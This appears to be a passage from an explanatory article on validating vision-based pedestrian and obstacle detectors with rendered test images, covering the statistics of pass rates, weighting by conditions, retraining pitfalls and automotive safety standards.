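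Researchers don't agree on which cues make networks robust. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes a major line of research that explains robustness by whether a network relies on texture or shape. It also cites a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several assumptions of this kind did not hold. Developers therefore can't assume that their detector recognises a child by shape.

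A generator makes it easy to test individual cues. Testers can remove the child but leave the shadow, hang the child's coat on a stand, or render the child with a plain grey surface. If the detector still marks a pedestrian where only the shadow remains, it relies at least partly on shadows.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, applied rendered tests to current pretrained models. One set of images, rendered in Unreal Engine 5, varies the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. Another gives the objects plain plastic colours. In the results below, each network converts an image into a vector and takes the label from the most similar labelled images. ObjectNet contains real photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

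| Network | ImageNet photographs | Rendered, several factors | Rendered, plain colours | ObjectNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 83.3% | 38.3% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 81.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| CLIP-L, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 34.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| DINOv3-B | 79.2% | 26.8% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 15.2% |

DINOv3-B, a smaller version of DINOv3-L, gave the most surprising result. It did reasonably well on the set with several factors but failed on most of the plainly coloured objects, while the larger version lost less than two points. It also did badly on ObjectNet, so the rendering is probably not the only reason for the failures. The test with several factors would not have revealed this weakness on its own.

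The rendered tests ranked the networks much as the real photographs in ObjectNet did. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the plain colours and 0.83 for the set with several factors, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rendered tests are therefore useful for choosing between networks. But a pass mark depends on the score itself, which is harder to trust. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on the set with several factors was 62.8% for pianos but only 0.8% for buses and 0.1% for cabinets. Leinberger attributes the low scores to the networks' reliance on texture, detail and context. But such low scores would be very surprising on ordinary photographs of buses, so the 3D models or the labels may also be at fault. When any label from the right broad category counted as correct, DINOv2-L's score on this set rose from 38.6% to 52.7%.

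Leinberger also reports weaker correlations with ImageNet-C, 0.49 for the plain colours and 0.65 for the other set. These figures need checking, because DINOv3-L scored 96% on ImageNet-C's corrupted images and only 83% on clean ones. The method excludes a test image from the comparison set only when the test set is ImageNet itself. If the comparison set contains the clean originals of the ImageNet-C images, a network can label a corrupted image correctly by matching it to its original.

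Heat maps can also help identify the cues a network uses. Leinberger used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer, and concluded that further training on labelled images often made networks rely more on the background. A heat map can show that a detector responds to the road beside a child instead of the child, but not whether a detector uses the child's outline, colour or texture, because all three are in the same place.

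### How far 300 passes limit the failure rate

Even if all three assumptions hold, a detector that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it fails in a share p of all scenes, and the 300 tests are independent, the probability that it passes all of them is

(1 − p)^300

A detector with a failure rate of 1% would pass 300 independent tests in a row only 4.9% of the time. After 300 passes, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular detector's failure rate is below that limit.

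If the detector passes every test, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 tests, and 0.01% requires about 30,000. If the detector fails one of the 300 tests, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The number of passed tests puts a reliable limit on the failure rate only if the tests are independent. Three hundred frames from ten journeys, with 30 nearly identical frames from each, are closer to ten tests than to 300. Ten passes with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence.

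The formula also requires scenes drawn at random from the conditions in which the detector will work, so it doesn't apply to the evenly spread scenes of a low-discrepancy sequence. Testers can make such a sequence random by shifting all its points by the same random amount and wrapping points that leave the range around to the other end. Repeating the test with several random shifts then gives an estimate of the uncertainty. But the estimated failure rate still assumes that every permitted value is equally common.

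### Weighting the results by how often conditions occur

Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of clear scenes and 10% of foggy ones, and fog makes up 5% of its use. Then

failure rate in use = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.6%

failure rate on an evenly split test = 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%

The two figures for the same detector differ by a factor of more than eight. Converting one into the other works like importance sampling and requires knowing how common fog is. If fog made up 10% of use, the failure rate in use would be 1.1%. Testers should also report the separate rates, because readers can't tell from an overall rate of 0.6% that the detector misses one child in ten in fog.

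The choice of scenes also affects what a perfect score can show. The next table compares two tests of 300 scenes, both with no failures. Each limit is calculated separately at 95% confidence.

| | Scenes drawn from use | Half clear, half foggy |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy scenes | About 15 | 150 |
| Limit on the failure rate in use | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Limit on the failure rate in fog | 18% | 2.0% |

The evenly split test gives a weaker limit on the overall failure rate because only 150 of its scenes cover the conditions that make up 95% of use, but it gives a far stronger limit for fog. If fog is the main danger, it is the better choice, even though its raw score doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

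Some test sets have no known weights. BENCH-C, the test set of Sui and colleagues, deliberately favours images on which corruption changes the behaviour of vision-language models. This makes differences between models easier to see, but nobody can convert the scores into a failure rate in use.

These limits apply to rendered scenes. In the invented example of 100 matched pairs, the detector missed the real child in 3 of the 70 scenes where it had found the rendered one. A detector with a perfect score on rendered images could therefore still fail on around 4% of real ones.

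### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose half of all prototypes are sound and fail in 0.1% of scenes, while the other half have a hidden weakness and fail in 10%. One passed test lowers the probability that a prototype has the weakness only from 50% to 47%, because even a weak prototype passes nine times out of ten. If the prototype fails that test instead, the probability rises to 99%. Lowering it to 4% takes about 30 passes in a row.

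With generated images, rendering errors can also cause a failure. If they alone make the detector fail in 2% of scenes, one failure raises the probability of a weakness to about 85% instead of 99%. Testers can investigate a failure by rendering the scene with other software, staging it with a dummy, or looking for similar moments in recorded drives, as the aircraft team did. If the detector also fails on the real images, it does not meet a requirement to find the child in every such scene, however many other tests it has passed. A pass can't show that the detector meets this requirement, because it may still fail in the next scene.

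Sahu and Carlan use this idea to judge test data. They consider new images valuable if adding them lowers the component's score, because the drop exposes a weakness. When they extended existing test sets for two components, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images, both scores fell. A lower score after such an extension doesn't mean that the component has got worse.

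### Retraining uses up the test

Developers usually retrain a network on the kinds of scene in which it failed. This can work well, as it did when Fremont and colleagues added scenes with close cars to the training data for squeezeDet. But the test images the network failed on can't show whether retraining has worked, because the network may have memorised them.

A network can learn to handle a corruption from very little exposure to it in training. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which inserts extreme pixel values, and reduced the share of impulse noise step by step. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero. A component could therefore pass a test because a few test images ended up in its training data, yet still fail on other hazards.

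A generator can easily supply new test scenes, but changing the positions of objects isn't enough if training and testing use the same 3D models of children, coats and streets. Testers should reserve some models and locations for the final test, along with the hazard they have kept out of training.

Repeated testing is a problem even if no test image gets into the training data. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the detector, each of which fails in 1% of scenes, and the versions fail in different scenes. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the developers release that version, it will still fail in 1% of scenes, even though the test seemed to rule out a failure rate that high.

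It helps to keep two sets of test images, one for development and one for acceptance. Developers can use the development set as often as they like but run the acceptance set only once, on the version they intend to release. If the detector fails, the acceptance images become part of the development set, and the testers generate new ones. They should also record how many versions they have tested this way, since with enough attempts, a version will eventually pass by luck.

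Retraining can also change results unrelated to the original failure. In Leinberger's tests on rendered images with several factors, further training on ImageNet lowered DINOv2-B's accuracy from 31.7% to 29.1% but raised CLIP-B's from 8.6% to 25.7%. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested, and testers have to rerun the whole test after retraining.

### The place of such tests in a safety argument

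Two international documents on road vehicles are particularly relevant to a learned pedestrian detector. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example when a detector works as built but misses a child in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary form of standard, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems.

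ISO 21448 distinguishes between hazardous scenarios that developers know about and those they don't. Generated tests are well suited to the known ones, since each entry on a hazard list can become a series of images with a required result. For unknown scenarios, developers have to provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Tests from a fixed list can't provide this evidence, though random scenes and searches may uncover new hazards. Sahu and Carlan point out that the standard requires test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on how to collect it.

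Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its datasets, test it and monitor it in operation. They combine the evidence in an assurance argument, which is a structured case for why the component is safe enough. Neither document sets a number of test images or a failure rate that would be sufficient for every detector. The manufacturer has to choose and justify these. Generated tests could support such an argument as follows:

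| Claim | Evidence from generated tests | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds children in fog down to a visibility of 150 m | Detection rate at each visibility, with confidence limits | Matched real images in fog |
| Its failure rate in use is low enough | Failure rate for each condition | How often each condition occurs, and how rendered and real results compare |
| It reports when it can't see | Results on negative test cases | Tests of how the vehicle responds to the report |
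| The list omits no important hazard | New failures from random scenes and searches | Recorded driving and incident reports |

Peleska and colleagues show how a test result could fit into a safety case for driverless freight trains. They use ISO 21448 together with ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous systems. Only the obstacle detector uses AI, so engineers can assess the rest of the train's control system under existing railway standards. Statistical tests estimate the detector's error rate.

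The target for the whole detection system is a hazard rate below one in ten million per hour, which is far too low to demonstrate by testing a single network. Peleska and colleagues therefore combine three subsystems, each with two channels. If the three subsystems disagree, the system switches to a safe state. They conclude that this design can already meet the target on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, using only cameras.

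This calculation depends on the subsystems failing independently, which generated tests can help check. Take three detectors with the failure rates in the fog example. If their failures were completely independent, all three would miss the same obstacle in 0.6% × 0.6% × 0.6% of scenes, or about one in five million. But fog affects all three at once. Even if their failures are independent within fog, all three miss the obstacle in one in 1,000 foggy scenes, or one in 20,000 scenes overall. Testers should therefore run all the detectors on the same hazardous scenes and count how often they fail together.
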